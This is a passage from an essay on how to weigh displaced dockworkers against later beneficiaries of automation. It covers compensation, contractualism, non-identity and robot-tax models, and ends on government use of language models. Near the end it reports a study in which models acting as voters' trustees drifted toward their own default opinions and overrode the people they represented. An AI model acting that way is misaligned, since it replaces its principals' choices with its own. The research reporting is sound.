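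The port plan is supposed to be acceptable because the region could fully compensate the dockworkers who lose from it. The dockworkers can object that if the region automates and pays them nothing, they are still worse off, so the region must either compensate them or justify the plan in some other way.

Defenders of the test can answer that a region makes hundreds of such decisions. The dockworker who loses from this one gains from others that bring cheaper food and faster trains, and if every reform had to compensate every loser, few reforms would happen. Over a lifetime, nearly everyone should gain overall. This is a good answer when losses are small and scattered. But someone who loses $100,000 at 52 would need to benefit from many other policies before she retires to make up for it, and in the German closures a quarter of the workers bore most of the losses.

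Broome (2018), in *Efficiency and Future Generations*, explains how people who are not yet born can pay people today through others whose lives overlap with both groups. Suppose a 30-year-old buys less for herself this year and lends the money to the region, which gives it to a dockworker for rent and food. When the lender is 60, workers born after the loan repay her through their taxes and buy less themselves. Real goods have in effect passed from those workers to the dockworker, even if the dockworker is dead by then.

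In *A World Climate Bank*, Broome and Foley (2016) propose a global scheme that would use bonds to compensate people who would lose from the shift away from fossil fuels. They deny that present people have a right to compensation for reducing their emissions, because those emissions unjustly harm others. The payment is meant to win the agreement of people who would otherwise refuse. Dockworkers do no such harm by unloading ships, so this reason for denying a right to compensation does not apply to them, but some other argument would be needed to show that they have one.

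Debt also shifts the risk to the new workers. The dockworkers would get their money for certain, while the new workers would owe $243 million even if the gain never arrived. If there is only an even chance of a $300 million gain, the new workers can expect to be $93 million worse off than if the region had left the port alone. Settling the dockworkers' complaint this way would therefore give the new workers a complaint too.

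### Many small gains against one ruined working life

Even if the region cannot or will not pay, it may still think a large enough total justifies the plan. Philosophers who follow John Rawls and Robert Nozick reply that people are separate and nobody experiences the total. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) illustrates this with a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make all the passengers late. It seems she should stop it however many passengers there are, because each will be only a little late and nobody suffers the sum of the delays.

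T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory, contractualism, that reaches this verdict. On his view, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, picks out two restrictions on what counts as reasonable. People may object only on behalf of a single person in a given position, never on behalf of a crowd. And they may not reject a principle because it burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Applied to the port, the argument is:

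1. The region must be able to justify its choice to each person separately, so it may only compare complaints one against one.
2. Each dockworker loses $100,000 if the port automates without compensation, and each new worker misses out on $30,000 if it doesn't.
3. The region should avoid the larger complaint.
4. So it should not automate without compensation, however many new workers would gain.

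The first premise is so strong that it would let one person with $31,000 at stake block gains of $30,000 each for a million people. Curran gives the more serious example of a choice between saving one person from death and saving ten from quadriplegia, where adding up the ten people's claims seems appropriate.

Many critics of aggregation therefore accept the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's partial version, in which smaller complaints may add up against a larger one if they are serious enough to be relevant to it. Under a test that Curran draws from Voorhoeve's work, a smaller harm is relevant if a person would be permitted to avoid it herself rather than prevent a stranger's larger harm. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a sore throat, so no number of sore throats can outweigh a death.

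Most people would allow a new worker to keep her $30,000 even if giving it up would spare a stranger a loss of $100,000. Her complaint is therefore relevant, so the complaints of the ten new workers for each dockworker can be added together, and the plan can go ahead. The result might be different if the same $300 million reached three million shoppers as $100 each, even though an ordinary sum of dollars would be the same. Refusing to give up $100 to save someone's livelihood looks hard to defend, so the shoppers' gains might not count against the dockworkers' losses at all.

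The $100,000 is also an average. If losses at the port were as uneven as in the German closures, the worst-hit quarter of workers would lose about $283,000 each. A gain of $30,000 is probably still relevant to a loss of that size, but much less obviously.

### Complaints under risk

Before the cranes arrive, nobody knows which dockworkers will lose the most, and contractualists disagree about how to weigh a loss when nobody knows who will bear it. Endörfer discusses ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly, each with a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling debris. On the ex ante view, each person's complaint is the severity of the injury multiplied by its probability, so air travel is permissible. On the ex post view, somebody will almost certainly be hit, and that person's complaint counts in full. Air travel would then be impermissible, because a severe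 injury outweighs any one passenger's benefit.

The port has a similar problem, because job loss raises death rates. If four in every thousand dockworkers would ordinarily die in a year, an increase like the one in Pennsylvania would add two to four deaths in the first year. No new worker's $30,000 matters as much as a life, so an ex post contractualist would have to reject the plan, along with most factory closures. An ex ante contractualist can say that each dockworker faces an extra risk of at most 0.4 percentage points. But the deaths are equally predictable on either view, and it is hard to see why not knowing who will die should matter so much.

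Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, thinks the ex ante view has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends the ex post view. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes discounting complaints for objective chance but not for ignorance. On that approach, the weight of a dockworker's complaint depends largely on whether his future is still a matter of chance when the region decides. If a sick parent and a lack of savings already ensure that he will never recover, his complaint counts in full, even though no official could identify him.

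Compensation partly solves the problem, though no payment can compensate the men who die. Endörfer compares paying $500,000 to each person whom debris injures with paying 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk. The two payments have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral person has no ex ante reason to prefer the first. Yet it would be callous to tell a farmer who has lost an arm that the 50 cents already compensated him. On the ex post view, paying him in full after the injury removes his reason to reject air travel, so air travel is permissible. Paying every dockworker a flat $100,000 has a milder form of the advance payment's fault, since it leaves the worst-hit quarter $183,000 short.

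Uncertainty about the later gains also matters. Curran imagines a philanthropist who can either save ten patients or halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country. The second option saves 50 lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody, and otherwise it will save all 100 million. Curran argues that both ex ante and ex post critics of aggregation should therefore save the ten, and that most attempts to help people in the very far future have the same weakness.

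The port is a much less extreme case. Even if the gain has only a 50% chance of arriving, a new worker's complaint shrinks to $15,000, not to a millionth of its size. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, considers a case closer to the port, in which a reliable mechanism would bring smaller benefits to many people in the long run. He finds that many views that limit aggregation would still put the strongest present claim first. That argument doesn't depend on the benefits coming later, because a crowd of people alive today with equally small gains would lose to the same claim.

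### People who would not otherwise exist

So far, we have assumed that each new worker has a complaint if the region keeps its old port. The non-identity problem puts that in doubt. Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, points out that the British miners' strike of 1974 made television close down an hour early, which changed the timing of thousands of conceptions and therefore which children were born. The effect spreads as those children grow up and have their own children.

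Automation affects which children are born because it disrupts family life. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2024) found more divorce, more cohabitation and fewer births within marriage in American regions with more industrial robots, though overall fertility did not change. *The Effect of Job Displacement on Couples' Fertility Decisions* (Huttunen and Kellokumpu, 2016) found three fewer births for every 100 women in Finland who lost their jobs when a plant closed, and no effect when men lost theirs. Even where the number of births stays the same, couples who separate, move or wait a year will have different children from those they would otherwise have had.

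Someone who wants to protect the dockworkers could build an argument on this:

1. A choice gives people a complaint only if it is worse for them than the alternative would have been.
2. Few of the people conceived in the region long after the decision would exist whichever option it chose.
3. Their lives will be worth living either way.
4. So they can have no complaint if the region keeps its old port, and the dockworkers' complaint faces almost no competition.

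This would not reduce a later person's weight to 0.8 or 0.5. It would remove most of the later gains from the comparison altogether.

Parfit disputes the first premise. He imagines two medical programmes that would each prevent 1,000 cases a year of the same handicap, with money for only one. The first would treat women during pregnancy, so a child who would have had the handicap is born without it. The second would advise women to wait two months before conceiving, so a different child is born without it. Cancelling the first is worse for 1,000 children a year, while cancelling the second is worse for no child. If only cancelling the first can give anyone a complaint, the first programme should be far more important, but Parfit judges the two equally worthwhile.

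He distinguishes three views about a bad effect that is worse for nobody: there is no objection to it, the objection is weaker than if someone were worse off, or the objection is just as strong. He leans toward the third but admits that some people he knows do not share his intuitions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, the standard impersonal alternative to the first premise is to maximise total wellbeing, whoever has it. That can favour a vast population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one whose members live well, a conclusion Parfit called repugnant. Some philosophers therefore try to combine impersonal value with a concern for particular people.

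This difficulty mostly doesn't arise in the port case, because either choice leads to roughly the same number of people. Even if all 1,000 dockworkers were women and the Finnish figure applied to them, there would be only 30 fewer children, compared with 10,000 new workers. Parfit's third view therefore seems the most plausible here, and it leaves the new workers' weight unchanged. An analyst who holds the middle view could lower that weight, but couldn't tell from the argument by how much.

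The problem doesn't arise for children who are already alive, because they exist whichever option the region picks. Broome extends this to anyone, born or not, who will exist whatever happens, which could include someone who later moves to the region from far away. On the strict argument, a girl who is nine today has a full claim, while a brother conceived two years after the decision probably has none, even though they may grow up in the same house and apply for the same jobs.

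Non-identity also upsets the idea of making some people better off and nobody worse off, on which the compensation test relies. The obvious repair is to compare only the people who exist under both options. Broome shows that this can go in a circle. In a version with invented names, three plans lead to the following lives:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Poor | Rich | Never born |
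| Plan 2 | Never born | Poor | Rich |
| Plan 3 | Rich | Never born | Poor |

Only Ben exists under both Plans 1 and 2, and he prefers Plan 1. Only Cara exists under both Plans 2 and 3, and she prefers Plan 2. But Ann prefers Plan 3 to Plan 1, so every plan loses to another.

Broome suggests judging plans by the preferences of people who will exist anyway and by the resources left for everybody else, whoever they turn out to be. If all the new workers are in the second group, borrowing to pay the dockworkers passes this test at 3 percent, because it leaves later people $57 million more in total, but fails at 4 percent. In a response to *A World Climate Bank*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius objects that the same total could leave people miserable if it is shared among many more of them. Choosing between total resources and resources per person requires a moral argument, which the test was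 supposed to avoid.

### What workers expected when they trained

The last argument rests on choices the dockworkers made before the plan existed. A 50-year-old dockworker learned her trade, bought a house near the docks and turned down other work because the port was hiring, and she cannot undo those choices now. If the region knew that people would rely on the old arrangements, and especially if it encouraged them to, it bears some responsibility for what they lose as a result. The region therefore owes the dockworkers something it does not owe the new workers, who have not committed themselves to anything yet.

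Trade unions and climate campaigners make a similar argument for a "just transition", in which coal and oil workers do not bear the losses from a change that benefits everyone else. In *Who should get what when governments change the rules*, Green (2019) treats coal workers and companies as typical losers from climate laws, and asks whether governments should soften such losses and for whom. The workers seem to have a better case than the companies, because a worker cannot spread a career over many trades the way a shareholder can spread savings over many companies.

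The most important objection comes from Kaplow (1986), who argues in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that uncertainty about government action is much like any other uncertainty, and that leaving people to deal with it through the market seems more efficient than government relief. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, summarises his two main reasons, which are that relief weakens the incentive to prepare for desirable changes and that people can insure against the risk if insurance markets work.

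The first reason has some force at the port. If three neighbouring ports already have driverless cranes, a dockworker who expects full compensation has less reason to learn another trade, and a 20-year-old has less reason to stay away from the docks. It matters little for someone who started in 1995, when hardly anyone could have planned around such cranes. The second reason is weak in either case. A dockworker can insure her house against fire, but she would struggle to find a policy that covers twenty years of lower wages. Workers who committed themselves before the warning signs therefore have a stronger claim than those who did so later, whatever their ages.

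However, relying on an arrangement gives people a claim only if the arrangement was fair. Landowners under the Corn Laws had good reason to expect high grain prices, since the law kept prices high at the expense of everyone who ate bread. Few people today would say that bread buyers owed landowners those profits forever. The claim is also mainly against whoever created the expectation. If a private operator had automated the port to keep up with a cheaper rival, the dockworkers would have lost just as much, but the government would not have broken any commitment.

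Some reasons for treating established workers differently do not require giving them extra weight. The legal economist Steven Shavell argues that people's past compliance with a rule can reduce the benefit of changing it. Suppose crane drivers have each paid $6,000 for a safety certificate, and the region considers replacing it with a better one that costs $8,000 and prevents $5,000 worth of accidents per driver. A newcomer has to buy one or the other, so the better certificate costs only $2,000 extra and is worth buying. An existing driver would have to pay the full $8,000, which is more than the $5,000 benefit. The region should therefore let existing drivers keep the old certificate, even though it counts every dollar equally.

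This also shows the limits of sorting people by when they start work. A 19-year-old in the last month of a crane apprenticeship has relied on the old arrangements too, and may have earned nothing from them yet.

### When the losers are rich and the gainers poor

It is easy to sympathize with dockworkers, so suppose instead that software replaces 1,000 harbour pilots, who guide ships into port and earn three times the average income. They lose $100,000 each. Thirty years later, 10,000 people in a district that is still poor gain $30,000 each. Their income is half of today's average. If η is 1, the pilots' loss counts as $33 million and the later gain as $600 million, so a weighted sum strongly favours the software.

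The compensation test gives the same result as before because it ignores income. But if the region borrowed at 3 percent to pay the pilots in full, people with a sixth of the pilots' income would have to repay $24,300 each, and the weighted net gain would fall from $567 million to $114 million. Broome and Foley hold that most of the benefit of controlling climate change should go to the poor and to those who have emitted little, with only a small share for the rich, even if nobody is made worse off. That principle supports paying the pilots less, or having well-off taxpayers finance the payment today.

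Comparing complaints one by one no longer protects the average pilot. The strength of a complaint depends on how much a loss affects someone's life, and with the same weights a pilot's $100,000 counts as $33,000 and a later person's $30,000 as $60,000. So even a contractualist who refuses all aggregation would introduce the software. A pilot who lost $283,000 could still object, because that counts as about $94,000, which is more than the later person's $60,000, and the true figure would be higher for such a large loss.

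The non-identity argument gives the least acceptable result. If the later people have not yet been conceived, it allows the region to leave them poor for the sake of well-paid pilots, on the grounds that hardly any of them would have existed otherwise. It gives no reason to favor the pilots if the later people are already children in the district's schools.

The pilots' best argument is about their expectations, and it holds whatever their income. A pilot may have borrowed money and trained for years to get a licence that the region issued. That is a reason to give her notice or to repay training costs she has not yet earned back, but a poor reason to guarantee her three times the average income until she retires, particularly if her high pay already compensated her for the risk of change. If pilots earned so much because the region licensed so few of them, they are in much the same position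 as the landowners of 1846.

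## Equal weights with different treatment during the transition

A government that gives everyone the same weight and thinks it owes a 52-year-old dockworker no compensation can still have a reason to protect her more than a 19-year-old who is still choosing a trade. The promise of support can draw young people into jobs that are about to disappear, but it cannot change what she trained for in the 1990s.

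### Taxing robots until the older workers retire

In *Should Robots be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) put this argument into a model of the American economy. Robots can take over the tasks of routine workers, and they make non-routine workers more productive. People choose one kind of work before they start and cannot switch during their four-decade careers. As robots get cheaper, routine pay falls and non-routine pay rises.

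The government in the model wants to help routine workers, but it can see only what people earn, not their occupations or hours. Suppose a routine worker earns $800 a week by working 40 hours at $20 an hour. A non-routine worker who makes $40 an hour could earn the same $800 in 20 hours and collect the same support. More generous support makes this more tempting, so the government has to limit the support.

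A tax on robots eases the problem because it raises routine pay and lowers non-routine pay. If routine pay rises to $22 an hour and non-routine pay falls to $38, the non-routine worker needs about 23 hours to match the routine worker's income, and the government can be more generous. The tax also makes firms use fewer robots than would be most productive. A small tax wastes little, since the first robots that firms give up were barely cheaper than the workers. Bill Gates proposed a robot tax for a different reason, to replace the income tax that displaced workers no longer pay. In this model automation raises total tax revenue, so the government has no shortfall to make up.

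The best tax is about 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third, and zero once the last people who chose their work before automation have retired. (The detailed results give 8.5, 3.1 and 0.8 percent for the decades from 1988 to 2017.) People who choose later get less help if they pick routine work, which gives them a reason to learn something else. In the first decade, 68 percent of new workers choose non-routine work under this plan, compared with 55 percent under existing taxes.

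This calculation gives everyone alive in the same decade the same weight. The government still treats an older routine worker more generously than a young one, because only the young worker's choice responds to what the government offers.

The weights are far from equal across decades. Guerreiro and colleagues multiply wellbeing by 0.39 for each decade, a δ of almost 10 percent a year, so wellbeing in thirty years counts for 6 percent as much as wellbeing today. They chose 0.39 to fit the model to the economy before automation, not to express a view about later people. A lower δ could change the best tax rates, but older workers would still be unable to change their skills, and new workers would still be able to choose theirs.

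A promise to stop helping is also hard to keep. In ten years, some of today's 19-year-olds will be 29-year-old dockworkers who can no longer retrain, and a government that gives everyone equal weight will want to help them too. If young people expect this help, they have less reason to avoid dock work.

The problem was less severe in many earlier economic changes. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles note in their VoxEU summary that these changes often happened so slowly that older workers kept their jobs and their children adapted instead. The sudden switch to dial telephones was an exception.

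### When displaced workers cannot borrow

Guerreiro and colleagues accept some waste in order to help poorer workers. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find a reason to slow automation that applies even if the government does not aim to help the poor.

Suppose a displaced dockworker earns $30,000 this year but can expect $55,000 in six years, once she has retrained and found a better job. She would like to borrow against that income to pay her mortgage, but no bank will lend to her. A dollar now is therefore worth much more to her than a dollar later. The port's owners can borrow, so they decide when to automate by comparing costs and savings at the market interest rate. They have no reason to consider that automating cuts her income in the years when she most needs the money.

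In the basic model, a tax on automation combined with labour market programmes can make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off. Beraja and Zorzi choose weights that remove any reason to move money from rich to poor, which in effect cancels the extra value of a dollar to a displaced worker. Even with these weights, slowing automation is still worthwhile.

They then fit a more detailed version to American data. The best tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It lengthens the time to get halfway to full automation from 16 years to 22. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent. For people who each spend $50,000 a year, that is a gain of $400 a year for the first group and losses of $95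 and $40 for the others. So in this version the delay leaves some people worse off, including those who start work later.

The overall gain is 0.20 percent. An earlier draft, *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022), put it at about 4 percent. Both versions support slowing automation, but their estimates differ too much for the exact size of the benefit to be reliable.

### How quickly to phase out the tax

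Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, derive a formula for the best tax at each point in the transition. In the simplest case, it is the sum over all groups of workers of:

(group's total pay ÷ spending on the technology) × (extra value of a dollar to the group) × (sensitivity of the group's pay)

The second factor is how much more an extra dollar is worth to someone in the group than to the average person. The third is the percentage by which the group's pay falls when firms use 1 percent more of the technology.

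Suppose the dockworkers together earn $70 million a year and the port spends $50 million a year on driverless equipment. A dollar is worth 20 percent more to a dockworker than to the average person, and 1 percent more equipment lowers dockworkers' pay by 0.3 percent. Their part of the sum is 70/50 × 0.20 × 0.3, which is a tax of 8.4 percent. When half of them have found other work and the port spends twice as much on equipment, the tax falls to 2.1 percent. It should shrink because it helps fewer people and discourages more investment.

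In their introduction, Lehr and Restrepo put the best tax on automating routine jobs in the United States at 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, while their detailed results range from 7 to 16 percent. The rate depends on whether workers can borrow and whether they share the risk of being among the last to find other work. In the scenario with the fastest phase-out, the tax falls to 1 percent by 2020. Without the tax, automation lowers the affected workers' wellbeing, measured in consumption, by 1 to 3 percent and raises everyone else's by about 8 percent. The tax improves the affected workers' outcome by 2 to 4 percentage points and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points.

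When workers can save, the best policy is to delay all automation for four or five years. Lehr and Restrepo point out that this is equivalent to announcing the technology in advance. The region could do the same by announcing now that the cranes will arrive in five years, which would give dockworkers time to save and look for other work.

These results assume that workers move very slowly. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 2.7 percent of the affected workers move to unaffected jobs each year, so it would take about 26 years for half of them to leave. They infer this from how far routine workers' pay fell behind, not from counts of actual moves, so someone who left quickly for a badly paid job would look much like someone who stayed. The difference matters because a robot tax props up pay in the old occupation, which doesn't help a dockworker who has already lost her job and become a security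 guard.

Colombia shows how much the speed of movement matters. It cut its import tariffs drastically between 1990 and 1992. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that such a rapid cut would have been justified if about 20 percent of workers in the exposed industries had left each year, and they estimate that 3 percent did. The best plan would have kept a quarter of the original protection in place in 2000.

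They count every household's wellbeing equally but discount it at 5 percent a year. They treat each household as a family line in which parents care about their children as much as about themselves, and the children start work in unaffected jobs. The loss of 1 to 3 percent therefore already includes the children's better prospects, so the workers' own loss must be larger. The Canadian evidence on poor families suggests that some children would not start out so well.

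### Results against a robot tax

*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds that the best robot tax is zero under its main assumptions, because the tax discourages investment too much. Of the taxes it compares, a consumption tax does the most good. The zero robot tax conflicts less with the other models than it appears to, because the paper compares the economy before automation with the economy after it has fully adjusted, and by then the best tax in the other three models is also zero. The paper also assumes the government can send money directly to the unskilled workers whom automation displaces. Lehr and Restrepo find that a government that can pay exactly the people who lose has no reason to tax the technology at any stage.

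*Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, 2025) does study the transition, and its result is harder to reconcile with a temporary tax. It considers only what is best for workers and recommends lower taxes on capital and lower transfers while automation spreads. But workers gain only 0.7 percent from this policy and business owners gain 21.6 percent, so anyone who gives even a little weight to inequality might reject it. The result also concerns taxes on capital in general, whereas a robot tax applies only to the machines that replace people.

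The best tax may also start late instead of fading away. Szkróbka and colleagues (2026) model an economy with manual workers, cognitive workers and AI, and find that the government should start taxing AI when cognitive workers begin to consider manual jobs. That could happen only after AI is good at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In that case, a tax that starts high and falls to zero would tax AI at the wrong time.

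Officials would also have to decide what to tax. A driverless crane is easy to identify, but scheduling software that lets one planner do the work of three is not. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports doubts about whether governments could define and administer such taxes, and notes that South Korea's "robot tax" was really a change to a tax credit for investment in automation. According to Beraja and Zorzi, American taxes favour automation, so a government could begin by removing that advantage.

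### What delay costs later workers

Suppose the region postpones the cranes by five years, which delays both the newcomers' gain and the dockworkers' loss by five years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the present value of the gain falls from $124 million to $107 million, and the present value of the loss falls from $100 million to $86 million. If a fifth of that loss disappears because some dockworkers retire or find other work first, $69 million is left. The plan's net value rises from $24 million to $38 million.

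Ignoring discounting, the delay raises the total as long as it removes at least 4 percent of the dockworkers' loss. But the workers closest to retirement have the fewest years of pay to lose, so if a fifth of the dockworkers retire during the delay, the loss may fall by much less than a fifth. The port would also have to stop hiring young dockworkers during that time, or they would lose out too. With the delay, people who start work in year 30 would miss gains that go to those who start five years later.

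Sometimes automation, rather than delay, hurts later cohorts. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) studies careers in which people must do junior work before senior work. If machines take over junior tasks, junior pay falls. Senior pay rises, because cheaper junior work makes experienced people more productive. Workers would rather have the money sooner, so fewer enter the career, and eventually there are fewer experienced people. If the machines are only slightly cheaper than the junior workers, the economy eventually produces less than before.

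Workers who are already senior gain, because they get the higher pay without first going through the years of lower pay. Any policy that prevents the long-run decline therefore makes some workers worse off. In this situation, equal weights give no reason to protect experienced workers from automation, and taxing automation might help later cohorts at the expense of those workers. Asriyan and colleagues estimate that American robots have saved enough money to raise total output, although people leaving the labour force cancelled out nearly all the growth in GDP. Their model fits today's young workers in AI-exposed jobs better than it fits the dockworkers, who are losing their own jobs.

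### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new pay for a limited time. Suppose a dockworker goes from $70,000 to $55,000 a year. A scheme that covered half the gap for two years would pay her $15,000 in total. It would pay nothing to a colleague who quickly found a job that paid as well as the old one, so it suits the uneven losses in the German closures better than a flat payment. Unlike unemployment benefits, it also addresses the lower hourly pay that makes up most of the long-run loss. But someone who never finds another job gets nothing from it.

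Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers displaced by trade, has offered wage insurance of up to $10,000. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average worker in an automated occupation to help as much as their best tax. For the thousand dockworkers, that is $20 million, a fifth of what they lose. Paying it nationwide would cost far more than the programme's budget.

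The programme has also had trouble reaching the people it was meant for. Officials had to certify that each group of workers had lost their jobs because of trade, a process Lehr and Restrepo describe as costly and subjective. They cite an estimate that payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of earnings that workers lost to trade. These problems are the main reason they recommend taxing the technology, even though direct payments would be better in principle. In their model, more generous general benefits do not replace the tax, because most of the extra money goes to people whom automation has not harmed.

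Retraining would deal with the cause of the problem if it worked reliably. Beraja and Zorzi cite research by Card and colleagues (2018) that found mixed results for programmes to help people back into work, and other research that found unintended effects. A course can help the person who takes it but do little for the region if she gets a job another applicant would have got. Retraining also does less for workers close to retirement, who have little time to use a new skill.

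Some recent proposals combine direct help for displaced workers with a way to fund it. According to *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms automate too much because displaced workers spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. If a layoff reduces spending by $1,000 across ten equally affected firms, the firm responsible loses only $100 in sales. The paper proposes a tax that would charge that firm for the other $900. The revenue could fund payments to displaced workers in the short run and retraining in the longer run. To set the tax, however, the tax office would need to know how much each firm had automated.

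*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) proposes taxing workers whose pay rises because of AI, by just enough to keep displaced workers' pay from falling. Neither group would be worse off than before. The tax rate would have to change as AI improves, and the government would need to tell the two groups apart, which Guerreiro and colleagues assume it cannot do.

Displaced workers are easy to identify at a single port, because the region has a list of the thousand dockworkers and can check what each of them earns in later years. It could introduce the cranes on schedule, top up the wages of those who end up in worse jobs and support those who find none. If AI gradually lowers pay across hundreds of occupations, no such list exists, and a temporary tax or a slower rollout becomes easier to justify.

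## How language models weigh people in policy advice, and who may set the weights

An official choosing between a robot tax, wage insurance and a five-year delay might ask a language model to compare them. Some governments already use these models for similar work. The best-documented cases are American and mostly concern regulations.

### Language models in government offices

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. ProPublica, which reviewed the department's records, reports that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The next month the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that getting a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, rather than a perfect rule or even a very good one. By then the department had used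 AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

Small governments also use language models to write policy. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes how Lee Spell, the manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, used ChatGPT to write the city's laws and policies. When he needed rules for data centers, he gave it a proposal from another Georgia county and asked for a Kingsland version. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the city council passed the result unanimously and that one member praised the work without knowing who had done it. An ordinance adapted this way keeps whatever balance the other county struck between landowners and their neighbours.

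The clearest example of built-in weights is SweetREX, a tool for finding regulations to abolish. *FAR from the APA*, a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, reports that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency used SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of federal housing rules. Its developers set it to look for rules that were expensive for private companies, held back new business ideas or classified people by race, according to *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), which appeared in the socialist magazine Jacobin but draws on released government documents. These criteria make a firm's costs a reason to remove a rule and leave out the rule's effects on workers.

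The housing department's instructions added a second weight by treating the proposed eliminations as "the default case", FedScoop reports. Staff who disagreed had to record their reasons. If the tool proposed 50 deletions and staff had time to defend only ten rules, the other 40 would be deleted, however much good they did. FedScoop's source could not tell whether the department had changed any rule on the tool's advice.

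Government agencies also use language models to sort public comments on proposed rules. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses one to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. In the SweetREX workflow released by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026), software groups comments by argument, and lawyers then select arguments for the final rule.

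Counting opinions is risky if the count affects the decision. *AI-Generated Regulations* (Raso, 2025) compared a final rule drafted by a model with the one the Department of Transportation issued. The model's recommendations seemed to follow the number of people who held a position more than the strength of their evidence. That was an early test, and Raso expected later models to do better. At the port, a dockworkers' union or a shipping association could send a thousand comments in a week. People who will start work in thirty years would send none, so a draft that followed the numbers would in effect give them a weight of zero.

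Even a summary can determine whose losses an official sees. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes an experiment in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle used four methods to find the main themes in 63 United Nations documents. One method was a script that sent each document to a GPT model with fixed instructions. It produced 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine using their own criteria. They conclude that whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist. If a summary of the port consultation merged "dockworkers' losses" into "economic effects", the official might never learn that the dockworkers had a separate complaint.

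### Voting for someone else's long-term good

Political theorists distinguish two kinds of representative. A delegate votes as the people she represents would, and a trustee votes for what she judges best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion betrays them.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models act as both delegates and trustees. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional Americans, and then GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku voted on each person's behalf. Some proposals were contested, such as raising the level of immigration. Others covered five subjects on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and free trade.

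As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well each outcome would serve that person in each of six five-year periods. The researchers then combined the scores:

total for an option = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅

Here *u*₀ is the score for the first five years, and α, between 0 and 1, is how much each period counts relative to the one before it. A second version used only one short-term and one long-term score. Suppose that, over six periods, the model scores automation for a young dockworker at 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and scores keeping the old port at 60, 55, 50, 50, 45 and 40. If α is 1, automation wins by 330 to 300. If α is 0.8, it loses by 180 to 193. The vote changes when α is about 0.88, equivalent to a discount rate of 2.6 percent a year.

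Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its default position, the answer it gave without being told about a voter. On the contested proposals, Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default for 57 percent of the voters when it acted as a delegate, and for 72 percent when it acted as a trustee and long-term interests dominated. Agreement also rose for Claude Haiku (from 65 to 78 percent), GPT-4o (from 63 to 83) and GPT-4o mini (from 62 to 73). Across the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent.

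On the subjects where experts agree, the trustees moved towards the expert view. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. Fulay and colleagues count this as a benefit of the trustee's role, and it may be one. But every model's default already matched the expert view on these subjects, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees used better judgment or just moved towards the model's default.

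The shift was greatest for Republican and lower-income voters. A poor displaced dockworker is therefore the kind of person whose opinions a trustee would override most. But the voters were fictional, so some of the gap may come from crude guesses about what poorer people think.

This experiment weighs a voter's present against their own future. A dockworker who accepts five bad years for 25 better ones gets the better years herself, whereas the port's later gains go to other people. The method would be even harder to check in an appraisal of the port, because a model would have to score the lives of thousands of people who cannot say whether the scores are right. The model's own opinions could also easily influence those scores.

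### Sharing work among strong and weak workers

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, came closer to the problem of dividing something between people. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each of 63 simulations, the model handed out 50 questions, one at a time, to 12 recipients of unequal ability. A question stood for a job opportunity, so a recipient who got more of them counted as better off. If one recipient failed, the model could pass the question to another. The researchers used three measures:

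efficiency = correct answers ÷ cost of producing all the answers

fairness = 1 − Gini coefficient

score = fairness × efficiency

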